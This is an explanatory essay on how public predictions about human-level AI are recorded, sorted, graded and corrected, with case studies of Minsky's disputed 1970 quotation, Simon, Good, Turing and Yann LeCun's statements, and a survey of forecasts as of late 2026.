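# How AI researchers' public statements about human-level AI are recorded, checked and corrected

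## What is being recorded: statements about when and how human-level AI will arrive

Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can. People were predicting its arrival before the field had a name. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, and guessed that by 2000 machines would pass about 30% of the time. A magazine writer in 1970 thought human-level AI was imminent, and a philosopher argued in 1987 that nobody could build it at all. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, call such predictions "as confident as they are diverse". Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress* that AI Impacts, a research project on advanced AI, knew of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

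The people making these statements include heads of AI companies, university researchers and professional forecasters. They predict when human-level AI will arrive, and they argue about which methods will produce it and how dangerous it will be. People in the field call an estimate of the arrival date a "timeline", and their most common name for human-level AI is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term has no agreed meaning, which is much of the reason their statements are hard to check.

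### What counts as human-level AI

Small changes in how a survey defines human-level AI can change which event respondents are forecasting. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked two groups of machine-learning researchers about different definitions. One group forecast "human-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The other group, who had also answered a 2016 survey, forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that outperformed typical workers but cost ten times as much could meet the first definition but not the second. The first group gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and the second gave high-level machine intelligence the same chance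 by 2076. However, the second group had only 49 people, and the difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with strong results in forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on commercial sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition requires more skill than the 2019 wording for human-level AI, which could delay the date by years. But it leaves out manual work, and since robots lag behind software, the date could instead be years earlier.

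Company leaders have their own terms. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "powerful AI", which his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks.

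Two people can name the same year and still disagree. Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, said in 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. That is close to Legg's 2028, but Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, which asks whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could derive general relativity. Few people could pass that test, so such a system belongs with full AGI on Legg's scale, and Hassabis expects it at least a couple of years earlier than Legg does.

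A forecast year can also refer to different points in a range of possibilities. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put a date in the title of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research. They later explained that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians, the years by which they thought the chance reached one half, were somewhat later. Someone can consistently believe that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and that AGI will probably arrive after it, because the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

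Some speakers are forecasting something other than human-level AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of that autumn's revised forecasts, lists six end points that people have in mind when they discuss timelines. They include a system with particular capabilities, some effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. The first may come years before the last, which may never happen.

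### Facts, forecasts and stances

A single article by one researcher often mixes statements that have to be checked in different ways. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, opened a list of predictions for 2026 with a review of the previous year, in which he wrote that "LLMs still aren't reliable". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and it learns from huge quantities of text.) Marcus's statement is a factual claim about systems that existed at the time, so anyone who disputes it can test those systems, once both sides agree on how many errors make a system unreliable. A few lines later, he made a dated forecast: "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." Readers have to wait until the end of 2027 to check it, and by then they need to know what Marcus would accept as AGI.

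A stance is a position on how AI works, or on how people should handle it, that comes with no date and no measurable outcome. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was until recently chief AI scientist at Meta, holds that large language models are a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how he left Meta to found AMI, a company pursuing the alternative of "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves. This view guides a research programme and may well be right, but an observer cannot tell from it what to look for in any given year.

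LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and his reasons are easier to check than that conclusion. In an interview that the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he compared a large language model with a four-year-old child. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each about a word long and three bytes in size. That comes to less than 100 terabytes, or nearly all the text on the public internet. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which comes to about 115 terabytes. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish the conclusion because it doesn't measure how much is learned from each byte. A recorder who files the whole argument as a single claim will either treat the conclusion as being as reliable as the arithmetic or reject both.

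Reports of other people's beliefs about the future are also easy to misfile as forecasts. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is a factual claim about what Coxon's colleagues think. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, confirmed the claim and added a personal forecast of a more than 10% chance within the next decade.

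Armstrong and Sotala offer a finer division, which covers only claims about the future. For them a prediction is anything that constrains what we expect to happen, so "this is impossible" counts as much as "this will happen in 2030". They sort AI predictions into four types:

- **Timelines and outcome predictions** say when AI will reach some milestone. Turing's guess about the year 2000 is one.
- **Scenarios** are conditional. If certain conditions hold, certain results follow: if human-level AI is easy to copy and cheap to run, ordinary people will face mass unemployment.
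- **Plans** are conditional on somebody's decision. If a team scans a human brain and simulates the scan on a computer, it will have built an AI.
- **Issues and metastatements** point to a problem with some or all approaches, or describe the field as a whole. The physicist David Deutsch's view that AI needs a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology belongs here.

The types overlap, as Armstrong and Sotala admit, and recent statements can fit more than one. LeCun's claim about text is an issue, while AMI's research programme is a plan. *AI 2027* tells a story but says it aims for predictive accuracy, so it is partly a timeline. The type affects how to judge whether a prediction failed. For example, a plan to scan the brain is not refuted if nobody ever tries it.

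### Why anyone keeps a record

People with money and power hear these statements and may act on them. Zhang and colleagues argue that forecasts of AI progress could help governments and international organisations decide how to regulate the technology. Ezra Karger, the economist who leads LEAP, told *The Economist* that "good forecasts matter" when the plausible outcomes include AI automating an appreciable share of white-collar work or consuming a tenth of America's electricity (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The same article warns that some of the grandest claims may be made partly for marketing.

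Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that warnings of extinction have made the leading AI companies richer, because venture capitalists respond to each one by investing billions more. This is a guess about investors' motives and would be hard to prove. The size of the public audience is easier to establish. Hubinger's post with the 10% figure had 37.2 million views. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such talk from company heads is "incredibly destructive", including for a frightened public. LeCun and Marcus agree that the warnings do damage, but LeCun thinks they hurt the industry, which is nearly the opposite of the effect Marcus describes.

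A listener cannot simply trust the experts, because they contradict one another, as Armstrong and Sotala found when they compared 95 timelines from six decades. Credentials do not show whom to believe either. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and he is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI's dangers. When equally distinguished people disagree this much, some of them must be wrong. An outsider has little evidence for judging which ones, but can look at how their earlier statements turned out.

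### What experts expected in late 2026

The statements in the table below were all current in autumn 2026. The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, gives its latest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The State of AI Report is an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its 2026 edition ends with a two-word prediction, "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to score it.

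| Who | Event | Expectation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, November | The same automated AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 | Mowshowitz |
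| State of AI Report, October | AGI, with no definition | 2027 | Lee |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | Kanchwala |
| LEAP experts, April–May | AGI as the panel defines it | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Gary Marcus, list for 2026 | AGI | Not in 2026 or 2027 | Marcus |
| Yann LeCun, November | Human-level AI from text alone | Never | IT之家 |

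Definitions explain only part of this spread. The AI Futures Project's second event, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, is if anything harder than LEAP's AGI, which has to beat only the 90th percentile. Yet the project gives it roughly even odds before 2028, while the median LEAP expert puts only a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. LEAP's cost limits and commercial product requirement might add some delay, but hardly two decades, so the two groups must also hold different beliefs about how AI will develop.

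LEAP's headline year of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving, which the survey defines as more than half of the panel agreeing that AGI exists. Panellists first gave the chance of this happening before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. They then said when it would happen, assuming it does. An expert who gave both median answers would see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives at all, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

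The median also doesn't show how much the experts differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, across all its questions, to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of forecasts also fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

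The panel and the AI Futures Project differ partly because they gave their forecasts at different times. The panel answered in spring. In the autumn METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI's own contribution. Lifland and colleagues say that report was the biggest single reason they changed their minds. Less than three months earlier, the member of their team who expected automated researchers soonest had put the chance of their arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the evidence for much of this shift had been available for months. Either way, a forecast is close to useless as a record of what someone believes unless it is dated.

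The sceptics also differ from one another. Marcus denies that machines are superintelligent now but presumes that they eventually will be, so his dispute with the AI Futures Project is about dates and methods. Views on danger differ even more. Hubinger's estimate is 10% within a decade, while LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The median researcher in the 2019 survey fell in between, giving a 2% chance that human-level machines would turn out extremely bad in the long run, with human extinction as the example.

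### From statement to correction

Using a statement such as the prediction "AGI 2027" as evidence about its speaker takes several steps. First, someone has to record the exact words, who said them, where and on what date. The next step is to sort the statement by asking whether any observation could show it to be false. "AGI 2027" has a date and looks like a forecast, so it passes, but only barely.

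The prediction then needs terms, or resolution criteria, which set out what counts as the event, by when, and on whose evidence. "AGI 2027" lacks clear terms, because it might come true under Legg's definition of minimal AGI but fail under Hassabis's, and Benaich's report does not specify which applies. Once the terms are set and the deadline has passed, a grader (the forecaster, an outsider or a computer program) gives a verdict: right, partly right, wrong or not yet decidable. Many verdicts on one person's predictions make up a track record, which can be summarized in a score, such as the share that came true.

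The last step is correction, which is needed when the record misquotes the speaker, the speaker has changed position, or readers have misunderstood the statement. *AI 2027* made a correction of the last kind in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, by adding the note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year and that their medians were later.

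## Recording who said what, when and in what words

A usable record of a prediction includes the exact words, the speaker, the date, the venue, the surrounding passage, any deadline and degree of confidence the speaker gave, and a reference to the original. Many records of early AI predictions fall short of this. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced many of them to their original sources and often found that later accounts did not match the originals. He also examined a collection of 65 forecasts by individuals and reports that its compilers assembled much of it without access to the originals.

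Even a small cut can remove the part of a sentence that a grader needs. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a sentence that opens "Within a generation, I am convinced", predicts that machines would take over all but a few "compartments of intellect", and ends with the problem of creating artificial intelligence "substantially solved". The entry *minsky-1967* in AGIRecord, an online log of such predictions, joins "Within a generation" directly to the closing words without marking the gap. The omitted words include "I am convinced", which shows how sure Minsky was, and the remark about compartments of intellect, which is the nearest he came to defining "solved". The entry counts a generation as thirty years, which gives 1997, and explains the choice, so a reader who prefers 25 years can work out 1992 instead.

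Recording the wrong date for a prediction can change its deadline. Herbert Simon, who founded the field with Allen Newell and a few others, announced that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Muehlhauser dates this to a talk Simon gave in 1957, while The New York Review of Books dates it to 1958 and credits it to both Simon and Newell. Both dates can be right if the talk was printed the year after Simon gave it. But Simon also predicted in the talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, so the deadline is 1967 or 1968 depending on the date recorded. The difference hardly matters for this prediction, because no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. It matters more for short forecasts, since a one-year error is half the length of a forecast made today that AGI is two years away.

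Recorders can also credit a forecast to the wrong person. In 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider wrote that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance, but he was repeating an Air Force study group's estimate. He expected people and computers to work in partnership for about 15 years before then, and added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Some predictions have no deadline. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A recorder should leave the deadline field blank, since any date would be the recorder's own.

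### ClaimReview

Since 2015, fact-checkers have had a standard format for part of this job, called ClaimReview. They add its tags to a web page's code so that search engines and other programs can identify the claim, who made it, when, and how the fact-checker rated it. The journalism institute Poynter (2025) reports that fact-checkers have tagged more than 250,000 articles this way, and the Duke Reporters' Lab launched a database of more than 180,000 rated claims for researchers to download. In June 2025 Google announced that it would stop displaying the tagged claims and verdicts in its search results. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact protested in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that fact-checkers got no warning. The format is open, so anyone can still use it.

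Google's guide for website owners, *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, requires each fact check to include a short summary of the claim, a rating and a web address. It only recommends including the speaker, the date and the place where the claim appeared. Google also advises keeping the summary under 75 characters so that it fits on a phone. The two most quoted predictions of early AI, one attributed to Minsky and one by Simon, are 108 and 83 characters long, so following this advice would mean cutting or paraphrasing both.

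Full Fact has tried to make the format capture more information. *Enriching Claim Reviews* (2021), which describes Full Fact's experience, recommends wider use of a separate entry for the claim itself, meaning a statement by an author that appears in one or more places. A single entry could then cover an interview, its reprint and a post that quotes it. The article also suggests linking names to Wikidata, a public database, so that programs can distinguish people or organisations with similar names.

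Extra fields are little use if the software fills them in wrongly. Full Fact's system labels every claim's author as an organisation, which its *Basic Usage of Claim Review* lists as a known issue. The system also seems to copy the place where a claim appeared into the field for its first appearance, so a reader couldn't rely on that field to find where a scientist first made a forecast.

ClaimReview can hold a forecast, but awkwardly. It has places for the words, speaker, date and link, but the properties Google supports include none for a deadline or a probability. Both would have to go into the summary, where a program cannot easily sort or compare them. The wider vocabulary has an expiry date, but it marks when a fact check is out of date. Google also requires a rating, so a recorder would have to enter something like "not yet due" for a forecast about 2030 and remember to update it later.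 AGIRecord's entry has a field for the predicted arrival, but not for the speaker's confidence.

Fact-checkers' habits are a bigger obstacle than the format. Schema.org, which maintains these tags, defines a *Claim* as "specific, factually-oriented", and fact-checkers generally don't check predictions. RJI, a journalism institute whose student fellow interviewed staff at three leading American fact-checking outlets, reports that predictions don't count as checkable statements. FactCheckNI, a Northern Irish fact-checker, says it cannot check a forecast that trade across the border will double within two years, but could check a claim that trade has doubled in the past two. The forecast can therefore be checked after two years, but only if somebody kept a record of it, which fact-checkers had no reason to do when it was made.

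### "In from three to eight years"

Perhaps the best-known prediction in the history of AI is attributed to Minsky, who may never have made it. The 20 November issue of Life (1970) carried an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In the article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" we would have a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky reportedly said the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Darrach wrote that he checked this with other researchers, many of whom thought the timetable somewhat wishful and wanted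 to allow 15 years.

Minsky denied saying the words attributed to him, which come from a journalist's account of a conversation. The record otherwise looks nearly complete, with a named speaker, a publication date, a deadline and a description of the machine.

Muehlhauser collected three accounts of the denial. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that Minsky was angry enough to produce "a long rebuttal and denial of quotations attributed to him". Daniel Crevier, another historian, wrote in 1993 that Minsky vehemently denied the sentence when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". The timing in Crevier's account makes his denial more credible, because in 1970 the deadline was still years away and the prediction had not yet failed. But the rebuttal seems to have disappeared. Muehlhauser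 was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy, so it is hard to check which quotations Minsky rejected or what he claimed to have said instead.

The rest of the article gives good reason to distrust it. Darrach describes following Shakey down a corridor at about four miles an hour, then watching it find a ramp, push the ramp against a platform, drive up and shove a block off the top. Bert Raphael, one of the project's heads, said the team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". Darrach claimed that Shakey, suitably equipped, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from earth, but according to Crevier it could barely manage a straight corridor. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan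 Turing "Ronald".

The misspellings only show carelessness. Raphael's charge that the reporter invented a demonstration is more serious, because someone who did that might also invent a quotation. However, nothing in Raphael's account suggests that he heard the conversation with Minsky, so the dispute over those words still rests on the reporter's account and Minsky's denial.

It is also unclear what Minsky believed in 1970. In the 1997 interview, more than 25 years later, he recalled sharing the "realism" of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who expected an intelligent system in four to four hundred years if people worked really hard. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that view is from 1981. The earliest for McCarthy saying anything like it is from 1977, when the range was "five to 500 years". A 1978 article gave the same range, but for domestic robots.

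Minsky's statements before 1970 were optimistic, but much less so than the one in *Life*. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and in the 1967 book he allowed a generation. He would have had to shorten his timeline sharply in three years to reach eight years at most. But people talk more freely to reporters than they write in textbooks, so he may have said it. Muehlhauser leaves the matter open, and the evidence doesn't support a much firmer conclusion.

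Later writers have mostly left out the doubt. *This week in The History of AI*, a web series, repeats the sentence and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". Keenable's *From Minsky to Musk, confident short-horizon AI forecasts keep outrunning reality*, a machine-generated list from August 2026, includes the sentence as a missed prediction, cites a secondary website and doesn't mention the denial. Muehlhauser's account is careful but slightly misquotes the sentence, saying the machine would be "able to" educate itself where Darrach wrote that it would "begin to". A fair record would list the sentence as Darrach's report of Minsky, note the denial, and not count the sentence in Minsky's track record. It could count the 1967 prediction, which Minsky published under his own name.

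### Simon and comparative advantage

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This is his most famous prediction, and nobody disputes that he wrote it. Writers commonly quote it as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980 and as proof that the field's founders wildly overestimated it.

The sentence comes from a passage about jobs in which Simon applied the economic doctrine of comparative advantage. Under this doctrine, each party should do the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. If a machine is a hundred times as fast as a person at accounts but only twice as fast at clearing rubble, a company with few machines will use them for the accounts and leave the rubble to people, even though the machines are better at both. Simon's sentence begins with the word "Technologically". In the next, which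 begins with "Economically", he wrote that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. He expected people to be only "somewhat less involved" in the day-to-day work of organisations.

Muehlhauser concludes from this that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI at all. That is possible, but the passage doesn't establish it. Comparative advantage applies even when one side is better at everything, so people could keep their jobs when machines were capable of doing all of them. Simon still predicted that capability, and no machine of 1980 came close to it. The passage does show that he didn't expect machines to have replaced human workers by then. A recorder who keeps the whole passage therefore has two forecasts to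 grade, one about what machines could do and a much milder one about how people would earn a living.

The date has also changed. American Heritage (2001) says Simon promised, around the time of Minsky's 1967 book, that machines would do any human work "by 1985". Twenty years from 1960 is 1980, so someone apparently counted from 1965. A reader who sees only the later version would think Simon's deadline was five years later than it was.

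### Turing and Good

Some early predictions have far better records, mainly because the people who made them published them. Turing's 1950 paper, for example, contains two forecasts for the end of the century. The measurable one is about how often a machine would pass as human in conversation. The other is about language: Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but predicted that by then one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

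Retellings can change the wording of even a published forecast. The New Atlantis summarises Turing's second forecast as being about what the "general public" would feel comfortable saying, but Turing wrote of "general educated opinion". The two groups might well answer a poll differently. Any reader can check Turing's wording in the paper, which is not possible for Minsky's conversation with Darrach.

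I.J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, published four forecasts in eleven years, and Muehlhauser quotes each one. Good expected machines to become able to design better machines, after which progress would be explosive.

| Year | Event | Expected date | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989) | "Odds on" that it happens within 100 years |
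| 1962 | A machine with a baby's intelligence, educated until it can design a better one | 1978 | A guess, "for what it is worth" |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far beyond any person in every intellectual activity | Before the end of the century | "More probable than not" |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | None beyond the range |

The full set of statements shows that he attached a margin or a probability to most of his dates and changed his mind in public. A record with only the second row would show only that he was confident about 1978 and wrong. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, his predicted date moved 16 years later, from 1978 to 1994. The 1965 statement doesn't show when the change happened, because "more probable than not" by 2000 fits both dates.

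The forecasts are also of different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. A merely useful artificial brain could arrive well before one that surpasses every human being. Good's 1962 forecast also included a cost with a margin of error, which few forecasters have given since. His figure was $10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0, or about $50 million to $5 billion.

### Deleted posts, clips and missing sources

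Today's researchers make many of their predictions in posts and interviews, which are easier to lose or distort than a printed paper. The Duke Reporters' Lab built MediaVault, an archive of images and videos that fact-checkers have analysed, after seeing too many posts disappear once fact-checkers had examined them. The archive would not include a written post giving someone's AGI timeline that no fact-checker has examined, so anyone who wants to grade that timeline in 2030 needs to save a dated copy now.

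Recordings survive better, but they are long, and people usually come across only excerpts. Full Fact (2025) uses AI tools to monitor transcripts of radio, podcasts and some television. Searching a transcript quickly finds the sentence that gives a predicted year, but it may miss the definition of AGI that the speaker gave twenty minutes earlier, or a condition such as "if investment continues". Anyone recording a statement should note its time in the recording as well as the words, and listen to what comes before and after it.

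Schema.org's *interpretedAsClaim* tag links a recording or other work to a claim that someone has taken from it, including a claim that was only implied or had to be translated. A companion tag names the person who interpreted the work, which is useful because two people can listen to the same podcast and write down different predictions. In July 2026, by Google's count, fewer than 1,000 web domains used *interpretedAsClaim*. Translation alone can lose a speaker's exact words. For example, IT之家 reported in Chinese on LeCun's argument about text, and translating that report back into English would not recover what he said.

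Other predictions are known only from people's memories. In an online argument about timelines, one participant recalled hearing that Dario Amodei had once expected AGI by 2024, but said they couldn't find a source and asked readers to supply one or correct the mistake. The participant was right to say so, but people repeating the story can easily leave out that caveat. Until someone finds a source, the prediction doesn't belong in Amodei's record, even if it fits what he has said since.

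Invented quotations are the hardest to catch, because there is no original to compare them with. The *Life* article is the clearest documented case of AI researchers complaining about them, with complaints from both Minsky's laboratory at MIT and Raphael's at Stanford. Later copies have made its quotations worse. Quotewise, a quotation website, joins three separate passages into a single speech by Minsky: the three-to-eight-year forecast, a remark that computers in control "might decide to keep us as pets", and a warning to the Pentagon. Dots mark the joins but don't show that several pages of the article separate the first two passages. In the article, the remark about pets follows a discussion of computers that run a country's economy or its nuclear defences, and isn't tied to any date. In the spliced version, it reads like the next stage of a forecast for the 1970s.

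American Heritage gives another version, in which Minsky followed his 1967 prediction with the remark that "within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets". It doesn't say on what occasion he said this. If Minsky said it in 1967, he made a dated forecast and it failed. If it is a garbled memory of the line in *Life*, then someone has reversed the meaning, moved it back three years and added a deadline to words that Minsky may never have spoken. Without an original source, a record should mark the remark "unsourced" and give no verdict on whether the forecast failed.

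## Sorting testable claims from untestable ones

A claim is testable, or falsifiable, if some possible observation would show it to be false. "Language models cannot plan" is testable because one language model that makes a real plan would refute it. No number of failures would prove it, though, since the next model might succeed. "Human-level AI will come one day" would be proved true by the first such machine. It is not testable in this sense, however, because even a thousand years without one would not refute it.

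A sceptic who says human-level AI will "never" arrive can be proved wrong but never proved right. The reverse is true of an optimist who says it will arrive "one day". Setting a date removes the optimist's advantage. "Human-level AI by 2030" and "no human-level AI by 2030" can both be checked by the same date, and one of them must be wrong if both speakers mean the same thing by human-level AI.

No single outcome can refute a probability strictly between 0% and 100%. Shane Legg's estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 will be consistent with the evidence whether or not it arrives by then. A single outcome can still help us compare two forecasters who gave different probabilities. If one said 90%, the other said 30%, and the event happened, an observer who started with no preference between them should now favour the first by 75% to 25%, because the first considered the event three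 times as likely. Judging one person's probabilities requires many forecasts and a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened.

Words like "could" commit a speaker to even less than a number does. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), a web page that grades public statements about AI, lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2023 that AGI could be achieved by 2025. It marks this as wrong, though it describes his language as equivocal. But by the scorecard's own wording, Altman said only that AGI by 2025 was possible, and something possible may still not happen, so the scorecard graded a forecast he did not make.

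### Why a claim may be untestable

Some claims stay untestable however carefully the speaker words them. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following written rules. The replies are so good that people outside think the person is fluent. Searle argued that the person understands nothing, and that the same is true of a computer running a program. On some versions of this "Chinese Room" argument, even an AI that behaved exactly like a human being would not be evidence against the argument. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2022 that large language models might already be slightly conscious. His claim has a similar problem, because nobody agrees on a test for consciousness. Such claims may still be true and may matter a lot. Armstrong and Sotala, who focus on what AI systems do, say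 they are not calling untestable claims meaningless.

Unlike the Chinese Room argument, most untestable statements about AI could be made testable if the speaker clarified them. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has said that AI will be more transformative than fire or electricity, but he gave no measure of transformation. Yann LeCun's prediction that open-source models will dominate proprietary ones is clearer, but has no deadline. Other claims, such as "AGI 2027", depend on a disputed definition. A recorder can write to any of these speakers and ask for a measure, a date or a definition.

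The few claims about human extinction need separate treatment. They have a clear test, but if extinction happened, nobody would be left to record the result.

### LeCun's statements, one by one

LeCun makes a good test case because he talks about the same subject often and in very different kinds of sentence.

| LeCun's claim | Date | What would refute it | How to file it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models are a dead end | July 2026 | Unclear until someone says what they don't lead to | Stance |
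| Training on text alone will never give human-level AI | January 2025 | A human-level AI trained only on text | Stance, though refutable |
| Language models are not capable of reasoning or complex planning | January 2025 | One demonstration that both sides accept | Factual claim about the models of the time |
| Within five years nobody in their right mind will use them as the central component | January 2025 | Sensible people still doing so in January 2030 | Dated forecast with loose terms |
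| No human-level AI within two years | January 2025 | Human-level AI by January 2027 | Dated forecast |
| No concern about human extinction | October 2026 | Nothing a survivor could observe | Stance |

The four claims from January 2025 come from one public discussion in Davos, transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. LeCun named four abilities essential to intelligent behaviour: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. He first said that current systems "really don't do very well" at these, and a few sentences later that language models "are not capable of any of this". If a language model produced a mediocre plan, that would contradict only the second statement. He also mentioned attempts to "bolt some warts on them" so that they could do a little of it. If a language model with extra training or added software then made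 a good plan, LeCun could attribute the success to the additions. The two sides would have to agree beforehand whether such a model still counts as a language model.

LeCun's later remarks make it hard to defend his denial that language models reason, if "reason" has its ordinary meaning. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports him telling an audience in Seoul that language models excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. Most people would say that programming and mathematics take reasoning. LeCun can answer that predicting a sequence isn't reasoning, but then his claim is about what happens inside the machine and can't be settled by listing what the machine can do.

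In July 2026 he offered a narrower denial. According to the French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" for video, industrial sensors and other signals from the real world. This is a smaller retreat from his Davos remarks than it looks, because he had already said there that AI systems could pass the bar exam and solve equations. As evidence he pointed to the absence of domestic robots and of "level five" cars, which would drive themselves anywhere without human help. Anyone can check whether such machines exist, but they are an imperfect test of his claim, since a level-five car that worked by a method other than a language model would support it.

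LeCun's five-year forecast has a deadline, but the forecast exists in at least two versions. The Forum's transcript garbles the first, following "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore" with "It is not as kind of the central component of any AI system". AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) gives the more natural "at least not as the central component of an AI system". AIwire is probably right, since the transcript also has "financial model" where LeCun evidently said "foundation model". With that qualification, he could be right even if language models survive as minor parts of larger systems. But later in the same session he said without qualification that they are "not going to be with us five years from now". A recorder should log both versions and check them against the recording.

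The phrase "nobody in their right mind" also makes LeCun's prediction hard to refute, because he could say that anyone still using a language model in 2030 is not in their right mind. Speakers on the other side exaggerate in the same way. At Davos a year later, according to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei said that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year. If that claim is taken literally, a single developer with work left to do in January 2027 would refute it. A grader has to apply the same standard to both predictions, whether that means reading "all" and "nobody" literally or allowing for exaggeration.

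Near the end of his argument about text and four-year-olds, which he was already making at Davos, LeCun said that human-level AI would not arrive within two years, despite what some people were saying. This is the most useful sentence of the session for a track record because it has a time limit and could turn out false, though he would still need to define "human-level".

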